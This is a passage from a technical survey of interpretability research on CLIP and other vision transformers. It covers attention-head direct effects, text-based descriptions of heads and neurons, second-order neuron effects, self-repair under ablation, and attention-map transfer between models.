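They then did the same with the attention layers, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. The class token's contribution to itself through attention also matters little. Averaging this contribution lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 only to 74.38%, so nearly all the useful direct contributions come from patch tokens.

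The feed-forward share looks somewhat larger in a harsher test. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) kept only the heads' direct effects and set everything else to zero. The average accuracy of a large OpenCLIP model fell from 70% to 62% over ten datasets, including satellite images and handwritten digits. Zeroing also removes the parts that are the same for every image, which may account for some of the loss.

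The heads' contributions are also partly redundant. When Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of heads whose outputs correlated best with the full image vector, average accuracy was 71%, as high as the intact model's. Keeping a random 5% of heads gave an accuracy of 33%.

### What a small direct effect leaves out

These results measure only direct effects, so they don't show that the feed-forward layers are unimportant. In a ViT-L/14, each feed-forward layer processes 257 tokens per image, but only its output at the class token directly affects the image vector, because CLIP discards the final patch tokens. Its outputs at the 256 patch tokens can reach the image vector only if a later attention head moves them to the class token. In the formula, x_i includes the outputs of all earlier feed-forward layers at patch i, so the decomposition counts them as part of the head's contribution.

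Even at the class token, the ablation alters the feed-forward output along only one route. Later heads still form their queries from the unaltered output, and later feed-forward layers still receive it.

The register neurons suggest how much this can matter. Setting ten of them to zero lowered the accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by almost 16 percentage points, whereas replacing the direct effects of all 36,864 neurons with their averages in a model of the same design lowered it by about three. The comparison is rough because one experiment used zeros and the other used averages, but it shows that neurons with almost no direct effect can be essential to attention. Measuring a neuron's second-order effect, which is what it contributes through later heads, requires a separate method.

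### Describing heads in words

Since a head's direct effect lies in the same space as text, one can look for sentences that describe how it varies between images. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. For a head with outputs c_1 to c_K on K images, it looks for a set T of m descriptions that explains as much of the variance as possible:

$$V(T) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2$$

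Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that the text vectors in T can express as a weighted sum. Principal component analysis (PCA) solves the same problem when any direction is allowed. With a fixed list of sentences there is no such formula, so TEXTSPAN builds the set one sentence at a time:

1. It collects the head's outputs on many images.
2. It encodes a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and projects them onto the space that the head's outputs span.
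3. It computes the dot product of each sentence with every output and picks the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
4. It removes the direction of the chosen sentence from all outputs and all other sentences.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has m sentences.

Step 4 prevents the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.44) and "round" at (0, 1). The dot products have a variance of 4.5 for "red", about 3.7 for "crimson" and 0.5 for "round", so "red" comes first. Removing the "red" direction shrinks "crimson" to (0, 0.44) and reduces its variance to about 0.1, so "round" comes second.

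Gandelsman and colleagues applied TEXTSPAN to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They then named the heads themselves, after reading the sentences. Layers and heads count from 0:

| Head | Name | Some of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; An isosceles triangle; An oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | A charcoal gray color; Sepia-toned photograph; Image with a red color |
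| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Image with six subjects; Image with four people; The number fifteen |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Locations | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Cyprus |
| Layer 21, head 4 | None | An image with dogs; A picture of a bridge; A photo with the letter R |

Many heads have mixed lists like the one in the last row. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right sentences, or the head may have a clear role only in combination with other heads.

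The pool also has more sentences for some roles than for others. It contains 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT, and after seeing the first results, the researchers asked for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. The list for a head that responds to colours can therefore contain five sentences about colours. If only one sentence in the pool describes a head's property, the rest of that head's list will be about something else.

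They replaced each head's output in these four layers with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else, including the feed-forward layers, with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This small drop is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems, because the value vectors have length 64. A head's output can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different sentences would cover most of them. The better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size tested, from 10 to 60.

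### Removing the location heads

If the names are right, removing the heads for one property should make the model rely on it less. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies a bird on the wrong background. They mean-ablated the direct effects of all heads they had named for locations, without any retraining. For ViT-L/14, the accuracies in each group were:

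| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The worst group's accuracy rose from 48% to 73%, with almost no loss for the other groups. However, ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by their names accounts for perhaps 15 of the 25 points. The gains over this control were smaller in the other models, with 57.5% against 52.3% for ViT-B/16 and 43.3% against 37.0% for ViT-H/14. The ablation also leaves in place any information about the background that these heads pass to later layers.

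### Heat maps from direct effects

Summing over layers and heads instead of positions gives a heat map. The score of patch i for a text t is

$$s_i(t) = \sum_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\,\big\langle M_{\mathrm{text}}(t),\; P\,W_O W_V\,x_i\big\rangle$$

A plain attention map contains only the first factor, the attention weight. The second factor measures the value vector along the direction that makes the image vector more similar to the text, as in the earlier three-patch example. Unlike attention weights, the scores depend on the text and can be negative.

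Gandelsman and colleagues compared such maps with object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images, after subtracting the average map over all class names:

| Map | Pixels correct | Overlap with object and background |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| Raw attention | 65.7% | 43.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 69.2% | 47.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3% | 44.5% |
| Direct effects | 75.2% | 54.5% |

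This tests localisation, so it doesn't establish that the map is faithful. But unlike attention weights, the scores add up to the attention layers' whole direct contribution to the match between image and text, if they are summed before the average is subtracted.

One can also draw the map for a single head and a single description. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a location head in layer 22 had "Photo taken in Paris, France" as its strongest description, and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. Such a map shows which tokens the head used and what it added to the output, but not why it attended to those tokens.

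### Class information in supervised models

In CLIP, most of the final vector comes directly from attention. Vilas and colleagues instead asked which layers in supervised ViTs add information about the correct class to any token. They applied the model's classifier to the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, and counted the tokens for which this output scored higher on the correct class than the layer's input.

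Attention layers exceeded chance at some depth in every model tested, and generally did better at the class token than at patch tokens. In most models, feed-forward layers exceeded chance only near the second-to-last block. Vilas and colleagues also measured how often a token's most likely class after a block matched the class favoured by the layer's output. This match rate peaked in the last block for attention layers, and in block 11 for the feed-forward layers of the 12-block models.

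The timing makes sense because no attention layer follows the last feed-forward layer. Anything that layer writes to a patch token cannot reach the class token, while the output of block 11 still can, through the last attention layer. In one model in the study, which instead classified images from the average of all patch tokens, the influence of the feed-forward layers peaked in the last block.

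They also compared the neurons' output vectors with the classifier's vector for each class. In deep blocks, many classes had a neuron whose output vector closely resembled the class's vector. One neuron in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 promoted rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls, and another promoted several kinds of spider. The most active neurons in the late feed-forward layers were more likely to promote the right class in correctly classified images than in misclassified ones.

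Vilas and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers make strong class-specific changes late in the network, while attention layers make weaker ones that begin earlier and affect more tokens. The comparison of strength is open to doubt because it treats each coordinate of a head's value vector as a unit like a neuron. Rotating these coordinates, and W_O with them, doesn't change the head's output, so the best match between a single coordinate and a class is partly arbitrary for attention, though not for neurons.

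The results are compatible with the small direct effect of feed-forward layers in CLIP. If a neuron in block 11 writes "spider" to a patch token and the last attention layer carries this to the class token, the decomposition counts the neuron's contribution as a direct effect of attention. Neither study applied both methods to one model to test this.

### Models without a text encoder

Most ViTs have no text encoder to compare a head's output with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this in two steps. A program called RepDecompose works backwards from the model's output, splits every linear step into a sum and stops at non-linear ones. This also works for models such as Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image. Then CompAlign learns a linear map f_i for each component,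 so that the mapped contributions c_i add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

$$\mathrm{Loss} = 1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without this term, a map could stretch a minor part of a component's output until that part looked like the main one.

The translation is imperfect. For DeiT, Balasubramanian and colleagues used the model's own classifier to find each component's ten best-fitting ImageNet classes and compared them with those found through CLIP. Only 18.5% matched exactly, a measure that doesn't count near misses, though this was better than the 8% they got with a single unrestricted map for all components.

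Averaging out the direct effects of layers, from the last one backwards, quickly reduced accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been averaged out. The concentration of direct effects in the last few layers is therefore not a general property of vision transformers.

Many components in these models also encoded the same property, and single components of Swin and MaxViT did not respond strongly to any property. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score each component, instead of naming it, by how well its output correlates with the full image vector along the directions of a property such as "location" or "colour".

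Averaging out the ten components most specific to location raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models, for example from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP. In CLIP it also lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 92.0% to 81.4%. The experiment did not include a comparison with removing random components.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to models that generate text, replacing the candidate sentences with the model's output vocabulary. In the language model Mistral-7B, they reversed the sign of the outputs of eight heads associated with country names. This harmed answers that were country names more than other answers, while doing the same to random heads made no significant difference.

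### How far to trust the names of heads

A head's five TEXTSPAN descriptions can suggest a role that most of them do not support. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had ChatGPT name the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models from these descriptions. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted the name. All five fitted for only 16.7% of heads in the worst model and 32.8% in the best. This standard is strict because all three judges had to agree, and at least four descriptions fitted for 48% and 63% of heads in the same two models. However, some of the names that passed, such as "Visual" and "Descriptive", were vague enough to fit almost anything.

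Removing the consistent heads tended to reduce accuracy more. Setting their attention weights to zero in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.2% to 51.7%, while removing the same number of random heads did much less damage across the datasets tested. Some effects also matched the heads' names. Removing that model's location heads lowered its accuracy at recognising the country where a photograph was taken from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated properties had little effect. The larger models lost less accuracy, probably because several heads carry the same information.

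A name may also describe only part of a head's output. Basile and colleagues applied a similar algorithm to only the first principal component of each head's output, the direction in which it varies most. For some heads, including the one for letters, this gave nearly the same descriptions as TEXTSPAN. But in late layers the first component accounts for only about 10% of the variance on average. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites the work of Basile and colleagues as another report of late heads that respond to letters. However, they analysed the same OpenCLIP design as the original study, so their result is weak evidence that other models have such heads.

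Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, object that TEXTSPAN's descriptions depend on the images used and that one name per head is too coarse. Their method, SITH, uses no images. It splits the matrix that combines a head's value and output weights into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from a token and one that it writes, and describes each written direction as a combination of a few text concepts. In layer 22, head 7 of ViT-L/14, the strongest written direction matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TEXTSPAN had described the same head with scenes from all four seasons, so the two methods agree here despite working differently. But SITH shows only what a head can write, because it leaves out the image and the attention weights that affect what the head does write.

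Another way to get finer units is to combine heads with neurons. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) argue that a model has far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to encode several. They studied a CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. The "neurons" are the channels that enter this layer, and each neuron-head pair makes its own contribution to the image vector.

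Bu and Gandelsman report that describing each neuron-head pair's contribution by a single direction leaves accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, whereas describing each neuron by one direction lowers it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from the algebra, since a pair always adds the same vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the image. Their finding that few pairs matter is more informative. Replacing the contributions of the least important 80% with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, and its pairing with one head responded mainly to butterflies on clothing. Some pairs, however, still responded to unrelated things.

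## Following one neuron through later attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct effects of CLIP's feed-forward layers hardly vary between images, so a neuron that influences the prediction must do so mainly through later layers. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, they studied one such route by calculating each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution through later attention heads. The calculation multiplies the neuron's activation at each patch by the attention weight that the patch receives, so it combines a neuron map with an attention map.

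### Why removing a neuron can hide its role

The more obvious way to include later layers is to replace a neuron's activation with its average, recompute all later layers, and record the change in the output, which is the neuron's indirect effect. This measure includes every path from the neuron to the output, but in CLIP it reveals little about a single neuron. Many neurons encode the same concept, so the others still supply it when one is averaged. Later components can also change their output in response, which researchers call self-repair.

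McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recorded the change in that score, which they call the total effect. They use "indirect" only for the part of this change that passes through other components. For most layers and prompts, the replacement lowered the score by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to lower the score at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

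Later layers partly compensated for a removed attention layer in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward layers often lower the score of the preferred word, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that raised it was removed. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across the whole range of training text, even when only a single head was removed, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

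Researchers disagree about whether self-repair involves backups that switch on. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups and search for components whose removal does more damage once the main components are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later component acts as a counterweight to the earlier one all along, and that removing the earlier one only releases it.

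To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the signal of one or two decisive neurons in four language models. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths well. Most of the 68 were counterweights. The researchers had chosen all the units from a list of those that write words about truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ among other units. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports corrections between layers on nearly all tokens in ordinary use, with nothing removed. The search by Gong and colleagues doesn't settle whether later units are backups or counterweights, because a counterweight would also become more important once the signal it opposes was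 removed.

The evidence from vision models is less detailed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studies an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which move information between tokens differently. Averaging out one of the smallest model's six attention layers lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, but averaging out all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single losses. Disturbances of the same size with shuffled coordinates lowered it by only 7.8 points. The attention layers seem to compensate for each other, although the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining layers change their output or were already redundant.

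### Activation times attention weight times direction

At token i, neuron n in layer l adds its activation a_n(x_i) times its output vector u_n to the residual stream. A head in a later layer multiplies everything in the stream by its value and output matrices and by the attention weight. These steps are linear apart from layer normalisation, so one can separate the neuron's share from the rest. Projecting this share into CLIP's image-text space with the matrix P, and adding up over later layers l′, heads h and tokens i, gives the second-order effect on image I:

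$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \underbrace{a_n(x_i)\,A^{(l',h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}}_{\text{depends on the image}}\;\underbrace{P\,W_O^{(l',h)}W_V^{(l',h)}\,u_n}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

A neuron has one fixed output direction for each later head. In a ViT-B/32, a neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) has 24 such directions, one for each head in the last two layers. Neurons in the last layer have no second-order effect because no attention layer follows them.

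Gandelsman and colleagues treat layer normalisation much as they did for direct effects. The scaling in layer normalisation changes the length of a neuron's contribution from image to image, but not the direction.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at one patch and 0.5 at another. A later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6, and its remaining weight goes to tokens where the neuron is inactive. The neuron's fixed direction for this head has a score of 2 for "dog".

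| Attention weights | From patch 1 (activation 3) | From patch 2 (activation 0.5) | Effect on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 3 × 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 | 3.7 |

Swapping the attention weights triples the effect, although the neuron's label and activations are the same in both rows. The head also affects the sign of the effect. If another head gave the patches weights of 0.1 and 0.6 but its fixed direction scored −1 for "dog", the neuron would lower the "dog" score by 0.6 through that head.

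### Second-order effects in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues tested where these effects matter in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They replaced the second-order effects of all 3,072 neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images, then measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the losses were spread over more layers.

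Each neuron's effect was significant on fewer than 2% of the images, so on average only about 60 of a layer's 3,072 neurons had a significant effect on a given image. Averaging out a neuron's effect everywhere except on the images where it was largest hardly changed accuracy, but averaging it out only on the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly.

The effect of a neuron also varies mostly in strength. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated it as

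$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

where r_n is the direction in which the neuron's largest effects vary most, x_n(I) is the strength on image I, and b_n is the average effect. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation barely changed the accuracy.

The approximation is less complete than that result suggests, because the main direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9. ImageNet classification may not depend on the remaining variance, or it may cancel out over thousands of neurons. A different task could be more sensitive to the missing variance.

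The researchers compared second-order and indirect effects by averaging out each kind for the whole of layer 9:

| Effect averaged out | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Removing the neurons' indirect effect did less damage than removing their second-order effect, even though the indirect effect includes more routes to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what was removed. The later layers can't do this when a second-order effect is removed, because the removal changes only the final sum, after those layers have already run with the neurons intact.

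But if later neurons in CLIP partly cancel the effects of earlier ones, as some do in language models, the 29.6% overstates how much the model depends on these neurons. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score for "dog" through later heads, and later neurons respond by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron and recomputing the later layers lowers the score by 1, the neuron's net contribution. Removing only the second-order effect lowers it by 3, because the −2 stays in place. The second-order effect is exact for the route through later heads, but it can be larger than the neuron's importance to the model as a whole.

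The size of the disturbance matters too. Kousar and Zia report that averaging out the attention output in the first layer of DeiT-Small caused a drop of 1.4 points, while a disturbance of the same size with shuffled coordinates caused a drop of 10.1. Gandelsman and colleagues did not match their two ablations for size, so the gap between 29.6% and 52.3% cannot be attributed to self-repair alone.

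### Describing a neuron with a few texts

The direction r_n lies in the space that CLIP shares with text, so one can express it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, M_{\mathrm{text}}(t_j)$$

At most m of the weights γ_j can be nonzero, and the weights can be negative. Gandelsman and colleagues find them with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the text that best matches the direction, subtracts what that text accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder, recalculating all the weights after each choice. Here all the texts add up to a single direction, whereas TEXTSPAN describes the many directions in which a head's output varies.

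The researchers tried the 10,000 and 30,000 most common English words, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written for the ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. Image descriptions worked better than single words when m was small. These are the leading words for four neurons in layer 9, with the signs of their weights:

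| Neuron | Leading words |
|---|---|
| 4 | +snowy, +frost, +closings, +advent |
| 391 | +woodworking, −swelling, +cedar, +heirloom |
| 2137 | +refreshments, +gelatin, +sour, +cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | +motorhome, +yacht, +cirrus, +cabriolet |

Neuron 2914 is polysemantic, and the images on which it had the largest effect show both cars and boats. An odd word doesn't always represent a separate concept. For example, "closings" probably belongs with "snowy", because schools close when it snows.

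The accuracy test is weak evidence that the words describe the neuron, because an algorithm that chooses 128 texts from a pool of 30,000 could also approximate many directions that have no clear meaning. Better evidence comes from the ten images on which each neuron had the largest effect, where the leading texts matched the objects shown. These may not be the images that activate the neuron most.

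Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to construct images that mislead CLIP, which tests whether the overlaps between concepts affect its predictions. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, for example, they

1. selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most affect the choice between "dog" and "deer",
2. collected the words in these neurons' descriptions that count towards "deer", leaving out synonyms of "deer",
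3. had a language model write image descriptions that combine a dog with things from this list, and
4. had an image generator draw 100 pictures from them.

They removed pictures that showed a deer or lacked a dog. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with descriptions based on indirect effects, with random neurons, and with words chosen only for their similarity to the difference between the two class names in CLIP's text space. The table gives the number of pictures per 100 that CLIP misclassified when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs:

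| Object shown → CLIP's answer | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Similar words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the pictures did not mislead CLIP, and for birds and frogs the lead over similar words was no larger than the variation between runs. But pictures based on random neurons also contained unrelated objects and almost never misled CLIP, so the presence of unrelated objects alone doesn't explain the errors. The descriptions identify some overlaps that influence CLIP's predictions.

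A description of r_n leaves out how strongly the neuron acts on a particular image. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, show why this matters, using sparse features of the class token after CLIP's last block. In their deletion tests, rankings based only on how well a feature's direction matches a text were less faithful than rankings that also used its activation. They estimate the contribution of feature j to the match y between an image vector x and a text t as

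$$R_j \propto a_j\,\big[\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\big]$$

where a_j is the feature's activation and v_j its direction after projection. The second term is there because CLIP compares angles, so a feature that points the same way as the image vector mostly makes that vector longer and hardly changes the match. The same applies to neurons. Their second-order effects add up as parts of the image vector, but the final match with a text depends on the whole vector.

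The descriptions also don't show which of a neuron's concepts made it active in a given image. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) separates a unit's concepts by their inputs. It collects the tokens at which the unit is most active, multiplies each incoming weight by the incoming value, and groups tokens with similar results. Each group becomes a subunit with its own share of the unit's incoming weights, and the subunits add up exactly to the original unit. The paper applies this method to DINOv2, among other models. For CLIP's car-and-boat neuron, such a split might distinguish a cabriolet from a yacht. But both subunits would feed one neuron with one output vector, so each later head would pass on the same direction for both.

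### Outlining objects with neurons

Second-order effects can also help choose which neurons' activation maps to use for outlining objects of a given class. Gandelsman and colleagues select the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose direction r_n has the largest dot product with the class name, ignoring the sign. They average the neurons' activation maps, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and count every patch above 0.5 as part of the object. Neither the neurons nor the model needs any training on outlines. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of ImageNet photographs with object masks, the results were:

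| Map | Pixels correct | Overlap with object and background |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 61.8% | 42.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 67.3% | 39.3% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.1% |
| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Direct effects of heads | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| Selected neurons | 78.1% | 59.0% |

The neuron maps cover more of each object, whereas the direct-effect maps tend to highlight its most distinctive parts. The neuron maps score slightly higher, but the test measures localisation rather than faithfulness. The final map contains no attention weights, because the later heads only help determine which neurons to average. A map that outlines the object well is therefore not evidence that the method has explained where the heads attend.

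Neurons did less well on their own when Bu and Gandelsman tested the convolutional CLIP model on photographs containing many classes. Maps from neurons reached an overlap of 16.5%, maps from heads 24.7%, and the products of matched neuron and head maps 26.2%. Adding the neurons to the heads helped slightly, but most of the information came from the heads. Both the model and the task differ from the earlier test, so it's unclear which explains the poor result for neurons.

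Bu and Gandelsman also object that the second-order effect adds up a neuron's contributions through all heads, even though each head can send them in a different direction. In their model, keeping only the contributions of the top 10% of neuron-head pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping only those of the top 10% of neurons. The objection is weaker for the CLIP vision transformers, where one direction per neuron was enough to preserve accuracy. Still, one could split the second-order formula by head and describe each part separately.

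### What the second-order effect leaves out

The formula holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the ordinary run, so it omits a neuron's influence on the queries and keys of later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this omission and leave it to future work. Register neurons, which create the bright spots in attention maps, are an extreme case of this influence.

The omitted part can be large. In the example where patch 1 has a weight of 0.6 and the neuron contributes 3.7, suppose the neuron's activity at patch 1 also raises that patch's attention score by 2. Without the neuron, the exponential of the score would be 7.4 times smaller, and the weight after the softmax would be 0.17. This lower weight would also apply to everything else in the patch's token. If this other content scores 4 for "dog", the neuron is responsible for another 0.43 × 4, or about 1.7. The second-order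 effect excludes this contribution because the other content came from other neurons or heads.

To measure this influence, we need to know what the queries and keys respond to. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) examines how they respond to position. Averaging the keys at each patch position over many images leaves a simple spatial pattern, which the paper fits with a quadratic function of the patch's coordinates. A query's dot products with this pattern depend on only five numbers, which can place a smooth peak of attention anywhere in the image. One could perhaps calculate how much each neuron changes these numbers, but that would leave out the part of the keys that depends on the image's content.

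The formula for the second-order effect also uses only the class token's attention weights, so it omits information that reaches the class token through another patch. For example, if a neuron responds to fur at one patch, a head in the next layer may copy this information to a neighbouring patch, and a later head may copy it from there to the class token.

The formula also leaves out routes through later feed-forward layers. A neuron in layer 8 of ViT-B/32 is followed by three attention layers and three feed-forward layers, and its signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives 64 routes. One is direct, three pass through a single attention layer, and the formula omits the other 60. A neuron in layer 0 has about four million routes, of which the formula covers 11. The number of routes doesn't show how much signal travels along them, but a small second-order effect in an early layer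 is no evidence that the neuron is unimportant, since an early edge detector, for example, could matter a great deal through the later neurons that use it.

Gandelsman and colleagues give a possible example of such interactions. In their attack on the choice between birds and frogs, a neuron that writes towards "dog" may not activate if another neuron is already writing towards "frog". This can't be predicted from a list of separate second-order effects.

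Other studies try to include these longer routes. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) ranks CLIP's neurons by an approximation of their indirect effect, then finds the three earlier neurons that matter most to each. This captures links between neurons, but it again relies on indirect effect, which self-repair can distort. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces predictions layer by layer through learned features instead of neurons. In its CLIP diagram for a photograph of a mobile phone, the route runs from a feature for an even blue colour in layer 3, through one for a keypad in layer 6, to one for communication devices in layer 9.

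## Whether attention patterns or learned features carry what a model knows

A neuron's second-order effect is calculated with the model's attention weights held fixed. In attention transfer, a new model (the student) receives the attention patterns of a trained model (the teacher) and learns everything else, including its neurons, from scratch. If the student does as well as a model that starts with all the teacher's weights, then most of the benefit of those weights came from the teacher's routing, meaning which tokens draw information from which others. If the student does worse, the teacher's features, meaning what its layers compute at each token, also contributed.

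### Copying and distilling attention maps

Li and colleagues tried two ways of passing on attention patterns. In attention copy, both networks process every image, and each head of the student combines its own value vectors with the teacher's attention weights:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_j A^{\text{teacher}}_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Everything except A belongs to the student, which has no queries or keys of its own. The teacher stays fixed and has to run alongside the student even after training. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and an extra term in the loss pulls them towards the teacher's:

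$$\mathrm{Loss} = \mathrm{Loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l,h} H\big(A^{\text{teacher}}_{l,h},\, A^{\text{student}}_{l,h}\big)$$

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's weights equal the teacher's. After training, the student works alone.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a ViT-L trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), so without class labels. The students learned to classify ImageNet:

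| How the ViT-L learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| With copied attention maps | 85.1% |
| With distilled attention maps | 85.7% |
| By fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7% |

Copying recovered 78% of the gain from fine-tuning, and distillation recovered all of it. Li and colleagues suspect that distillation did better because the student can depart from the teacher's maps where they don't suit classification. Two other results fit this explanation. Copying maps from a teacher already fine-tuned on the task gave 85.6% accuracy. With a weaker distillation term, distilling all 24 layers gave 85.1%, while distilling all but the last three gave 85.5%.

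Attention maps from an untrained teacher hurt the student's performance. Copying them gave 72.7% accuracy and distilling them gave 76.3%, both far below training from scratch. The student's own learning could not make up for the bad routing, so the gain from a trained teacher must come from what its maps contain.

The attention maps of a ViT-L contain about 15 million weights per image, from 384 heads with 197 × 197 weights each. These weights depend on the teacher's features through its queries and keys, so in attention copy the teacher's neurons still influence every prediction, although only through the routing. The experiment shows that the student can do without the teacher's features in its own residual stream, but not that good routing can arise without good features.

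### Which parts of the maps matter

Li and colleagues also copied the maps of only some layers and let the student learn the rest. Copying more layers always helped, though accuracy levelled off once the student had the maps of the last 15 layers. Late layers helped more than early ones. The student could apparently learn low-level features and their routing by itself, but benefited from guidance on how to combine them in later layers. When the number of copied heads was varied instead, accuracy levelled off at 12 of the 16 heads in each layer.

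Averaging the maps before copying them did much more damage:

| Teacher's maps averaged over | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% |
| Layers | 82.7% |
| Heads | 82.2% |
| Reading tokens | 79.9% |
| Images | 79.7% |

Every averaged version did worse than training from scratch. Averaging over images keeps the patterns that depend only on position, such as each patch attending to the patch above it, and removes those that depend on the content. The maps are therefore useful largely because of how they differ from image to image. Li and colleagues point out that studies of average attention patterns, such as Walmer and colleagues' comparison of six ViTs, cannot capture these differences.

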